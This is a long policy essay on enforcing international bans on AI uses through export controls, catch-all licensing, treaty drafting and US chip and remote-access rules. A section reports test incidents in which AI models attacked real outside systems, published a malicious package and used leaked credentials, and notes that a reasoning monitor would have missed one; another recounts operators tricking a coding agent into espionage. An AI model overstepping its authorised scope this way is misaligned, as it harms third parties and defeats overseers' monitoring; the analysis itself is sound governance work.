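# Enforcing International Prohibitions on What AI Models May Be Used to Do

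## What is to be prohibited, and what export controls offer

A use prohibition bans using an AI model for a named purpose, whatever else the model can do. Existing proposals cover nuclear launch decisions, mass surveillance and weapons that kill without human control, among other things. Export controls are laws that require a state's permission to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. Governments have long used them to keep industrial equipment out of foreign weapons programmes, so they may offer ways to police what buyers do with a product after the sale. No treaty gives anyone such powers over AI, but the United States, acting alone, has begun to apply its export laws to AI chips, rented computing power and models.

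Suppose states agreed that nobody may use an AI model to attack a power grid. The attacker could be a criminal gang, an intelligence service or a single person, and none of them will declare their purpose. Governments would have to write the rule into national law and set a penalty. The company that runs the model would have to notice when a customer's requests, each harmless alone, add up to a survey of a grid operator's network, and then cut the customer off. Companies that rent out computers would have to know something about customers who run their own models on them. If the attackers work for a government, that government would have to restrain them, and other governments would want a way to check whether it had. How hard each of these tasks is depends largely on where the model is located and who controls the computer that runs it.

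### Models, weights and computing power

A model here means a trained AI system that answers requests or carries out tasks. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. The weights are then stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model, copy it, or train it further, including to remove the refusals its maker put in.

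Most people who use the leading models never have a copy of that file. They have hosted access, which means they send requests over a network to a provider, the company that runs the model, and get answers back while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The provider can read the requests, decline them and close the account. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A grid attacker who downloads one can run it without going through a provider.

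He still needs computing power. Large models run on specialised chips, and data centres hold thousands of them. Training a leading model takes far more chips than serving one user. A person can buy these chips or rent time on someone else's, which may be in another country. A government that wants to stop the attack could therefore try to control the file, the service, or the chips.

### The parts of an export control

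Chips are the clearest example of how an export control works. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200, a second-tier AI chip from the American firm Nvidia, was still the most advanced one that China could buy with a license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The item here is the chip, which regulators identify by its technical properties. The destination is China, and the same chip may face a lighter rule or none if it goes to another country. The end user is whoever finally operates the chip, which may not be the firm that signs the order, since a distributor may order it and pass it on. The end use is what the chip is for, such as running a shopping assistant or designing a missile. The license is the government's permission for that particular transfer,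 often with conditions such as a ban on resale or a duty to let inspectors in. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on exports of dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses.

Most export controls are based on lists of items. If an item is listed, the exporter checks whether shipping it to the destination requires a license; if it isn't, the exporter can usually ship it without one. Catch-all controls are an exception that matters a good deal for use prohibitions. They require a license even for an unlisted item once the exporter knows, or the government tells it, that the buyer intends a forbidden end use. For example, an ordinary industrial pump needs no license until the seller learns that the customer is equipping a nerve-gas plant. US officials can impose this requirement by sending a company an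 "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a given transfer now needs a license. American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export."

Export licenses usually fail through diversion, when an item moves from its approved user or use to a forbidden one. Governments respond with end-use checks, in which an official or auditor visits to check whether the item's location, user and use match what the exporter declared. An inspector can confirm that a chip is in its rack, but its presence is weak evidence of what it computed last month. So even with physical goods, end-use controls rely heavily on facts about place and ownership, which are easier to establish than purpose.

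Anyone enforcing a rule against using AI to attack power grids could draw on export control's working body of law, the officials who administer it, and the companies that already employ people to comply with it. But export control governs only transfers to foreigners. A state that attacks a neighbour's grid with its own model on its own chips has exported nothing, so it needs no license.

### Three kinds of limit

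Public debate tends to use "red lines" for several different things. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the most prominent appeal for an international agreement, divides its examples into limits on uses and limits on what AI systems can do. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, draws nearly the same distinction. Export controls add another kind of restriction by setting conditions on access.

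Use prohibitions apply to the people and organisations that deploy a model. The OECD site gives the example of a rule that forbids anyone to deploy a system for mass surveillance in public spaces, even if the system is technically capable of it. The European Union's AI Act already bans public social scoring, subliminal manipulation and certain kinds of real-time biometric identification.

A capability limit is a rule against building, holding or supplying a model that is able to do a named thing. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives an example close to the power-grid case, a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. Such a limit appeals to enforcers because testers can examine a model before release and need not watch its customers afterwards. But the skill an attacker needs to find a hole in a grid operator's software is the same one the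 operator's engineers need to find and close it, and a capability limit takes it away from both. The OECD site's article describes a softer variant, in which the model may have the knowledge but must refuse to act on it, even under instruction and even against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The article concludes that developers of current language models probably could not prove that a model meets this requirement. Someone who holds the model's weights can also try to train the refusal away.

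Conditions on access restrict who may use a model, or the computers that run it, and on what terms, without changing the model's abilities. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. In June it had applied export controls to two models made by the American company Anthropic. Such conditions need not mention attacks on power grids. They work by proxy, keeping powerful tools from people the government distrusts, so they will miss attackers whom nobody distrusted and inconvenience many customers who meant no harm.

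Not every prohibition can take all three forms. For a rule that no AI may decide on a nuclear launch, a capability limit would be close to meaningless, because almost any model can output the word "launch" and the danger comes from an armed force connecting that output to a weapon. Restricting access would also do little, since the states concerned can mostly supply themselves with models. That leaves a use prohibition addressed to governments. For attacks on the power grid, all three forms are possible. A prohibition could forbid the attack, forbid any model that could carry it out, or require vetting of the people who may use such a model, and the choice determines whose conduct has to be monitored.

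### What governments have agreed so far

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the Global Call, a civil-society appeal they launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed it. They urge governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The appeal is not binding, its organisers endorse no specific red line, and there is nothing yet to check. The organisers' own next steps are more modest than the appeal's demand. For the end of 2026 they list either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them. Either would start a treaty process, with an enforceable rule still some years away. As of early December 2026, no international agreement of the kind the signatories want exists.

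Some international agreements already address the use of AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states that join it to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation that calls for a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is not legally binding. Neither agreement sets up a licensing system for models.

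The oldest commitment between the two leading AI powers concerns nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* recounts that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Lima in November 2024 that humans, and not AI, would make any decision to use them. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the wording from the American record of the meeting: "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment is political, with no provision for inspection. It is also narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest. The Global Call lists a ban on delegating launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" and describes the principle as one that Washington and Beijing already accept. On a plain reading, however, the Lima wording covers only the decision to use the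 weapons, and not early warning, targeting advice or the routing of orders.

In September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced that they had set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with a further round due by November, and had agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), refers to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) matches the American account, at least on this point. Bessent later described the channel as a direct way to alert the other side to serious incidents, and expected the dialogue to cover the sharing of testing methods as well, according to The Straits Times' *US and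 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The arrangement forbids nothing. Lonergan notes that it has no enforcement or verification and classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that rivals take to be more open with each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. It was still unfinished two days before the leaders met again. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

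The leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, produced what sounds like a real use prohibition, but the evidence for it is thin. Bessent told the television network CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing its flight path, while the second might cover only the opening of a campaign. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains neither rule. It reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, but it does not mention military decisions or indicate that Trump agreed. Euronews' *Trump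 rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Xi's appeal with Trump's warning at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side has explained how the rule would work. The public record of the agreement is one minister's oral summary of a conversation. It may well reflect a shared view, but it puts neither state under a legal duty, and nobody is responsible for checking compliance.

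Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. The talks have so far produced none, so inspectors would have no rules to check compliance against.

Nearly everything that Washington and Beijing have endorsed, or that governments have taken up in Geneva, concerns what armed forces do with their own systems. Export controls are least effective there, because the state using the systems is also the one that would have to enforce the rules. They are more effective against private customers, foreign buyers and the companies that serve them. A ban on AI attacks against power grids would need controls on those groups, but governments have no agreement on such attacks. Export controls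 could still restrict some armed forces, since a country without strong models or chips of its own has to get them from a supplier, which can set terms. But licensing is unlikely to be enough to enforce the Shenzhen statement.

### The steps from a rule to its enforcement

The organisers of the Global Call expect enforcement to combine a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Applying this plan to the power grid involves a series of separate tasks.

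States first have to agree on a rule that distinguishes an attack on a power grid from a test ordered by the grid's owner. Each state then has to turn the rule into national law, because a treaty between governments does not by itself bind a cloud company. The law can require a license to sell chips, rent out computing power or offer a strong model to certain customers. Licensing does little without checks on who the customer is, who owns it and whether the chips are at their declared location. The provider or a regulator then has to keep monitoring how customers use the model, since a customer that passed the checks can still use it to attack a grid later.

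All of that can happen inside one country. Other parties to the agreement will want verification, a way to confirm that the country is complying, preferably without exposing its military or commercial secrets. When a check or a foreign inspector finds a breach, somebody has to respond by closing an account, fining a company, withdrawing a license or, if the offender is a government, imposing a penalty that matters to it.

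## Writing a prohibition precisely enough to enforce

Drafters can define what they want to stop by listing items by their technical properties or by naming a forbidden purpose. Export control relies mostly on lists, because an exporter can check a product against a list without knowing the customer's plans. A prohibition on AI attacks against power grids has to rely mostly on purpose, because a model that helps attackers usually also helps the grid's own engineers.

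### Lists of technical properties

The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 states that coordinate their controls on missile exports, has an unusually exact list. Its members refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, according to Nonproliferation eLearning's online course *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*. An engineer can calculate both figures from the design, and a court can check the calculation.

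The most important control list for AI is that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, including software and electronics. It is not a treaty; members agree on the list by consensus, and each then writes it into its own law. As Nonproliferation eLearning explains, this works badly for new technology, because engineers often have no agreed standards on which to base technical parameters and governments disagree about the risks. Buyers can also choose a product just under the threshold to avoid the controls. For AI, US regulators have mostly used computing power as the parameter. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that this is a poor measure of danger, since Ukrainian forces run small models on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200.

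### "Specially designed" and "required"

Control lists also cover software and technology connected with a listed item, such as the guidance system of a missile. An AI model might count as either, and according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), each has its own test. Software is controlled if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of the listed item. Technology, which means specific information such as blueprints, formulae or manuals, is controlled only if it is "required" to reach the performance that put the item on the list. Wassenaar's definitions narrow this to the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for that performance.

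Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model to a foreign maker of guidance systems. The model was trained to write, translate and program for anyone, so it was not specially designed for missiles. It may well contain enough control theory to help the buyer's engineers, but textbooks and rival models do too, so it would be hard to argue that this model is peculiarly responsible for the missile's accuracy. The sale probably needs no license under the list, however useful the buyer finds the model. SIPRI makes the same argument about basic machine-learning algorithms, which in most cases would fail the "required" test even where the finished model is a controlled item. It also warns that controlling every transfer of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

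Specialised models are easier to classify because collecting and labelling data for a task leaves evidence of the developer's intent. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. No developer could plausibly present a model trained on it as general-purpose. Someone who further trains a general model on ways to disable grid-control software has also modified it for a purpose, which the training records could prove. An attacker who only types instructions into a hosted model has modified nothing, so neither test is much use against them.

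### Rules defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best-known treaty that defines its subject by purpose. Article II, as published by the OPCW, which administers the treaty, counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The Trench, a disarmament website, points out its advantage, which is that it covers substances invented after the treaty was drafted.

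The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what inspectors verify but do not limit the ban. This looks wise now that chemists have AI. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group warned that future threats may fall outside the schedules and recommended that the organisation's staff consider using AI tools to look for ways to make chemical warfare agents from unlisted chemicals.

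A purpose is easy to misstate, so the drafters also required that the types and quantities of a chemical be consistent with the permitted purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention, describes this requirement as an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent element. A firm that holds tonnes of a mustard-gas precursor but makes no product that needs it cannot meet the requirement by declaring a peaceful aim.

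AI has no obvious equivalent of quantity. A large utility testing its own network may make ten thousand requests about the weaknesses of a control system, while an attacker may need only fifty. The better indicator is probably whose systems the requests concern and whether the owner agreed. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that, by default, the convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its purpose is permitted. That default is tolerable for companies that handle nerve-agent precursors, but it would be absurd for a product that people use to write emails. A rule on AI therefore has to name the forbidden purposes and allow all others.

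Catch-all controls already work this way. According to Nonproliferation eLearning, they depend on good intelligence, so that officials can warn exporters, and on exporters looking into their own customers. But they cover only a narrow set of end uses. SIPRI lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the means of delivering them, and military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo. This list does not cover a criminal gang that wants to cut off a city's power for ransom.

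The European Union has extended the idea to human rights. Article 5 of its 2021 regulation on dual-use exports requires a license for unlisted cyber-surveillance items if the authorities have informed the exporter that the items may serve internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter whose own due diligence reveals such a use must notify the authorities. But the regulation covers only cyber-surveillance items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people. A general-purpose model that a police force uses to sort intercepted messages would probably fail that definition, even if everyone involved knew about this use. Drafters of a purpose rule should therefore omit "specially designed", because the phrase would again exclude items that are put to a prohibited use but weren't designed for it.

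### The bans in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices, and most of it has applied since 2 February 2025. Its wording varies a good deal between practices, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The ban on manipulative techniques covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting someone's behaviour in a harmful way, so a company can break it without intending to. The ban on inferring people's emotions applies only in workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. Police may use real-time face recognition in public spaces only for listed aims, such as searching for an abducted person, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance.

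In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the newest bans, which took effect on 2 December. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The tests differ for providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use it. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses the system for the purpose of producing such material, so accidental output does not count.

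According to the regulation's preamble, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, where participants discussed a stricter red line under which publicly deployed systems "must not be able to generate" child abuse material. Because that red line limits capability, a provider whose safeguards failed once would be in breach. The European version leaves room for argument about which safeguards are adequate, but a company can at least comply with it.

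Article 5 does not ban attacks on infrastructure. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its definition of a deployer excludes anyone engaged in "a personal non-professional activity", so a rule with the same definition might not cover a lone attacker with a grudge.

### The intrusion-software control

Governments' first attempt to control tools for breaking into computers went wrong. By 2013 researchers had traced commercial spyware from Western companies to governments that used it against dissidents. In December of that year the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls aimed at this trade. They defined "intrusion software" as software that is specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts data or alters a program's normal path so that it runs instructions supplied from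 outside. The controls covered the systems that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

The last item caused the trouble. A security researcher who finds a flaw often has to write a working exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to convince the vendor that it is real. By design, an exploit defeats a protection and makes the program run instructions from outside. If the vendor was in another country, sending it a full explanation of the exploit could count as exporting technology for the development of intrusion software. In May 2015 BIS proposed a US version that would have required licenses for every destination except Canada. Many security companies and researchers objected that a flaw might stay open for weeks while officials considered the license application. BIS never put the proposal into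 force, and American negotiators went back to Wassenaar to ask for changes.

The members amended the control in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it, or for "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the software entry toward the systems operators use to direct spyware, by replacing the broad word "operation" with "command and control". BIS published its own rule in October 2021, with a license exception for legitimate cybersecurity exports. An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the item against a computer system without the owner's permission.

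The 2013 drafters had described what the software does, which did not distinguish attack from defence. The amendments also took account of who receives the information and why, and the American exception added the owner's permission. The same problem is worse for a model that can both find and exploit software flaws, because one product can now do the work of the researcher, the exploit writer and the operator.

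Gupta and Reddie's proposed definition of AI weaponisation would run into the same problem. It would cover the intentional use of AI to cause harm, but also an "objective immediate capability" to do so, whatever the developer intended. A system able to generate exploits for unknown flaws would qualify. They have a serious reason for including capability, since intent is difficult to prove and a rule that depends on it is insufficient for prevention. But the capability test would classify any model good enough to protect a grid operator as a weapon, repeating the mistake of 2013 on a larger scale. It seems sensible to require checks on customers because of what a model can do, but not to find anyone guilty on that basis.

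### What people do with a model and what a model does

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the article on the OECD's AI policy site, separates unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours, which it attributes to flaws in a system's design. Having a model imitate a banker's voice to commit fraud is an unacceptable use, while a model telling a customer it is human, without being instructed to, is an unacceptable behaviour. A court can examine the fraudster's purpose, but the developer of the second model may not have intended any deception.

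Misuse of AI models is fairly common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use its Claude models for hacking, surveillance and fraud, among other things. But four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 are harder to classify.

The incidents all happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, which was false because of a configuration error, and were not told which systems were in scope. Anthropic found that they had broken into real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious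 software package on PyPI, an online library used by Python programmers. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to reach a security vendor's database.

Nobody would be to blame under a rule about purpose. The testers wanted a simulated break-in, and there is no sign that anyone at either company wanted an attack on an outsider. The models did not act entirely unasked either, since they had been told to attack something. Anthropic's experience is a warning against looking for the guilty purpose in the model instead. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. It had withdrawn this explanation by September, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the record with stronger signs that the systems were real and found that the model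 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task. It also found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A court that relied on the same text could make the same error. So a law on behaviour should probably require the people who run the model to isolate it during such tests, record which systems it may touch, and monitor what it does. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An inspector can check whether a test environment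 is isolated without settling what a model believed.

### Resolution 1540 and national law

The UN Security Council can order every state to pass the national laws needed to carry out an international rule. In 2003 the seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya exposed a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, a central figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The Council responded in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds all UN members because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. States must "take and enforce effective measures to establish domestic controls" against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including controls over related materials. They must also ban non-state actors from making, acquiring or using such weapons.

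The resolution contains no model law. Each government decides what is "effective" in its own circumstances, and a Council committee collects progress reports but cannot punish a state that does little. Even so, Nonproliferation eLearning credits the resolution with a significant increase in the creation and strengthening of export control systems worldwide, helped by programmes that trained officials and assisted governments.

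Resolution 1540 may already be relevant to a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, but it does not cover attacks on power grids. A similar resolution on AI could pass only if none of the Security Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, vetoed it. The Council would also have to state what it was banning. For nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, it could rely on existing treaties that already stated what was banned. SIPRI notes that nothing comparable exists for AI, since states have not codified which military and security applications pose overriding risks.

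### An example rule

The table contains a draft rule that states could adopt and write into their own law. It prohibits supplying AI for attacks on critical infrastructure, and no state has enacted it. The rule focuses on suppliers because computer-crime laws in most countries already cover the attacker, and because export-control officials know how to regulate suppliers.

| Element | Draft text |
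|---|---|
| Actor | Any person or organisation, public or private, that supplies AI to someone else. |
| Act | Giving a customer a model's weights, hosted access to a model, further training of a model, or computing power to run one, for an attack on critical infrastructure. An attack means entering, altering or disabling a computer system on which an essential service depends, without the permission of its operator. Preparing an attack counts. |
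| Knowledge | The supplier knows that the customer plans an attack; or an authority has told it so in writing; or it has seen facts that would make a competent supplier suspect an attack, and it carries on without inquiring. |
| Exceptions | Work that the operator has permitted in writing; research on systems that the customer owns or runs; reporting a flaw to those who can fix it; responding to an incident. |
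| Evidence | Requests and account records, the identity of the customer and the target, official notices, and proof of permission. A model's ability to carry out an attack is not enough, and neither is a model's own account of its situation. |

Most of these pieces come from existing law. The first two knowledge tests follow the triggers of catch-all controls, and the exceptions follow the 2017 amendments on intrusion software. The AI Act takes its definition of "critical infrastructure" from a 2022 EU directive, and other states could do the same. That definition in essence covers whatever is necessary for providing an essential service. The draft leaves out the words "specially designed".

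Requiring proof of permission has a precedent in the European Union's new ban on intimate images. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, a provider whose system is meant for making such images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A company that sells a model for testing the security of power stations could reasonably be required to collect and demonstrate the operator's consent, and to confirm it with the operator, since an attacker can forge a letter of consent.

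The third knowledge test is the one negotiators would probably fight over. Without it, a provider could avoid liability by never looking at what its customers do. If courts read it too broadly, cautious providers will turn away small security firms and independent researchers, who often find the flaws. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends handling such questions by marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

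The draft clearly allows a provider to serve a testing firm that has a contract with the grid operator and keeps its requests to the systems named in the contract. A provider that receives an official warning about a customer and keeps serving him because he pays well would clearly be in violation. A harder case is a customer who gives no employer, claims to be a student, and asks a model to map all the internet-facing equipment of one regional utility. The provider would have to ask him what the work is for and whether the utility knows about it, and stop helping him if he has no good answer. Regulators would need to publish many such cases before companies could predict how the next one would be decided.

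Participants at the London meeting, discussing AI that manipulates people, expected it to be hard to prove that a system had caused a specific harm, according to The Future Society. The draft avoids this difficulty because supplying the model is itself the breach, so a prosecutor need not prove that a power cut occurred or that the model caused it.

Governments are more likely to object to the words "public or private". The same participants expected governments and AI companies to cite national security to escape limits on advanced AI, and they would probably ask for a military exemption like the one in the AI Act. One possible compromise is to apply the rule only in peacetime, since the law of armed conflict already restricts attacks during a war. Fully exempting armed forces and intelligence services would make the rule easier to sign, but it would then not cover some of the most capable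 attackers.

The rule does not cover the Claude incidents, because nobody supplied a model for an attack on a real system. It also does not cover a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download, unless the developer has a particular customer whose plans it could know. Both cases would need separate duties.

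## How controlling access differs from controlling goods

A company can supply a dangerous capability by shipping a machine or by letting a customer use a model over a network. Officials have decades of practice controlling machines. Hosted access gives them an advantage they rarely had with goods, because the provider can monitor use and stop it. But nothing is shipped, and export law mainly regulates shipments.

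### A machine tool and a hosted model

A five-axis milling machine can cut complicated curved parts. Workshops that repair aircraft engines need such machines, and so do missile programmes, so governments put the more accurate ones on their control lists. When a US manufacturer gets an order from a repair shop abroad, it applies for a license, giving the buyer's name and address and the machine's intended use. Officials can spend weeks comparing the application with what they know about the buyer. After delivery, the manufacturer usually can't see which parts the machine cuts, though some manufacturers fit a device that locks the machine when somebody moves it. If the manufacturer later hears that the shop is working for a missile programme, it can refuse spare parts and repairs, but it can't take the machine back.

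An engineer at the same shop may also want a hosted model to write the machine's cutting programs. He opens an account and sends his first request a few minutes later. The weights stay in the provider's data centre. The provider has an email address, a payment card and an internet address that may give a false location, and it may know nothing about his employer. But it receives every request he makes. If he switches from turbine blades to missile nose cones, the provider has the requests that show the change and can close his account the same day.

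| | Machine tool | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The buyer can't easily make a second machine. | The user can't copy the model but can copy its answers freely. |
| Location | The machine stands in a workshop that an official can visit, though the owner may move or resell it. | The weights stay with the provider. The user may be anywhere and can disguise where. |
| Identity of the user | The license application names one buyer. | Customers open accounts in large numbers and can share them, resell them or use false names. |
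| Visibility of use | The seller sees little after delivery. | The provider can record every request and answer, but knows only what the customer tells it. |
| Power to withdraw | The seller can stop parts and service, but the machine keeps working. | The provider can end access at once, but the customer keeps the answers. |
| When a forbidden purpose becomes knowable | Mostly before the sale, from the buyer and the order; afterwards only through a visit or intelligence. | Mostly during use, once the requests add up to something. |

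The last two rows account for most of the difference in method. A mistake in licensing a machine is close to permanent, so officials check first. A provider can undo a mistake about a customer, so it can reasonably admit people after a lighter check if it keeps monitoring them. However, the customer will already have begun using the model by the time anyone has grounds for suspicion.

The best-documented case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state was using the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. The operators had deceived the model into treating the work as defensive security testing, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A company that had sold the group its laptops would probably never have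 learned of the campaign, whereas Anthropic detected it, though only after a small number of the intrusions had succeeded.

Providers are much weaker at establishing who their users are. In June 2026 the US government required a license before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or a contractual remedy. A provider can withdraw a hosted model very quickly, whereas a manufacturer could hardly switch off milling machines it had already delivered. But the provider can withdraw access selectively only if it already knows who its customers are. The risk of being cut off also gives foreign customers a reason to prefer something that nobody can switch off,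 such as a model whose weights they hold themselves.

Much of the provider's advantage disappears when customers rent computers and run their own software on them. A company that asked BIS about such services in 2008 said that the provider had "no visibility to the actual application run by the customer". Someone who surveys a power grid through a hosted model leaves a record of the survey with the provider. If he runs a downloaded model on rented chips instead, the owner of the chips may know only who is paying and how busy the machines are. These two kinds of access call for different duties, because the model's host can look for a forbidden purpose, while the owner of the chips mostly has to rely on knowing the customer.

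### How US controls moved from chips to access

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, found that regulators had aimed their AI controls mostly at hardware and kept the few software controls narrow. Chips suited the regulators' methods because a chip's performance can be measured, somebody has to ship it, and the buyer can't copy it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has expanded the chip controls intermittently since October 2022.

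The first attempt to control general-purpose models came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It also added model weights to the US control list, under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers had not published the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about four months to do that many.

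Model weights are more like a blueprint than a machine, and a leak is irreversible, so it is reasonable to require permission before they are exported. But 4E091 used the number of training operations as its threshold, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. It also controlled the transfer of weights, which most users never receive. A developer could have kept its weights in the United States and sold hosted access abroad, so 4E091 would have left a foreign customer free to use the most powerful models through an ordinary account.

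BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, under the Trump administration, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace it. The rule's text stayed in the regulations, so companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was itself legally a rule. BIS formally removed 4E091 and most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, so the control list no longer has an entry for the weights of such models.

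By then the government had begun to control access in other ways, including by attaching conditions to chip licenses. Under a rule of January 2026, BIS requires certain applicants for these licenses to list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there. The buyer must also screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips. A license exception for computers that predates the AI controls had a similar condition, which barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, even remotely. In 2009 BIS decided that this condition did not apply to cloud services where nobody could tell which machine a user was on.

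The November 2026 rule on remote computing goes further. It requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) described the aim as bringing protections on remote access into line with those on physical shipment. Legally, the rule still controls chips and treats renting them to these companies as a restricted end use, so BIS does not have to decide whether the rental itself is an export. But the rule applies only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so it appears not to cover a model hosted in Virginia on chips that never left the United States.

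### Whether remote use is an export

To apply export controls to a model hosted in Virginia, the government has to argue that a foreign customer receives an export when he uses it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether that export would be the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself. Export law developed around separate transfers of identifiable items, and a model that anyone can use at any time doesn't fit that pattern well.

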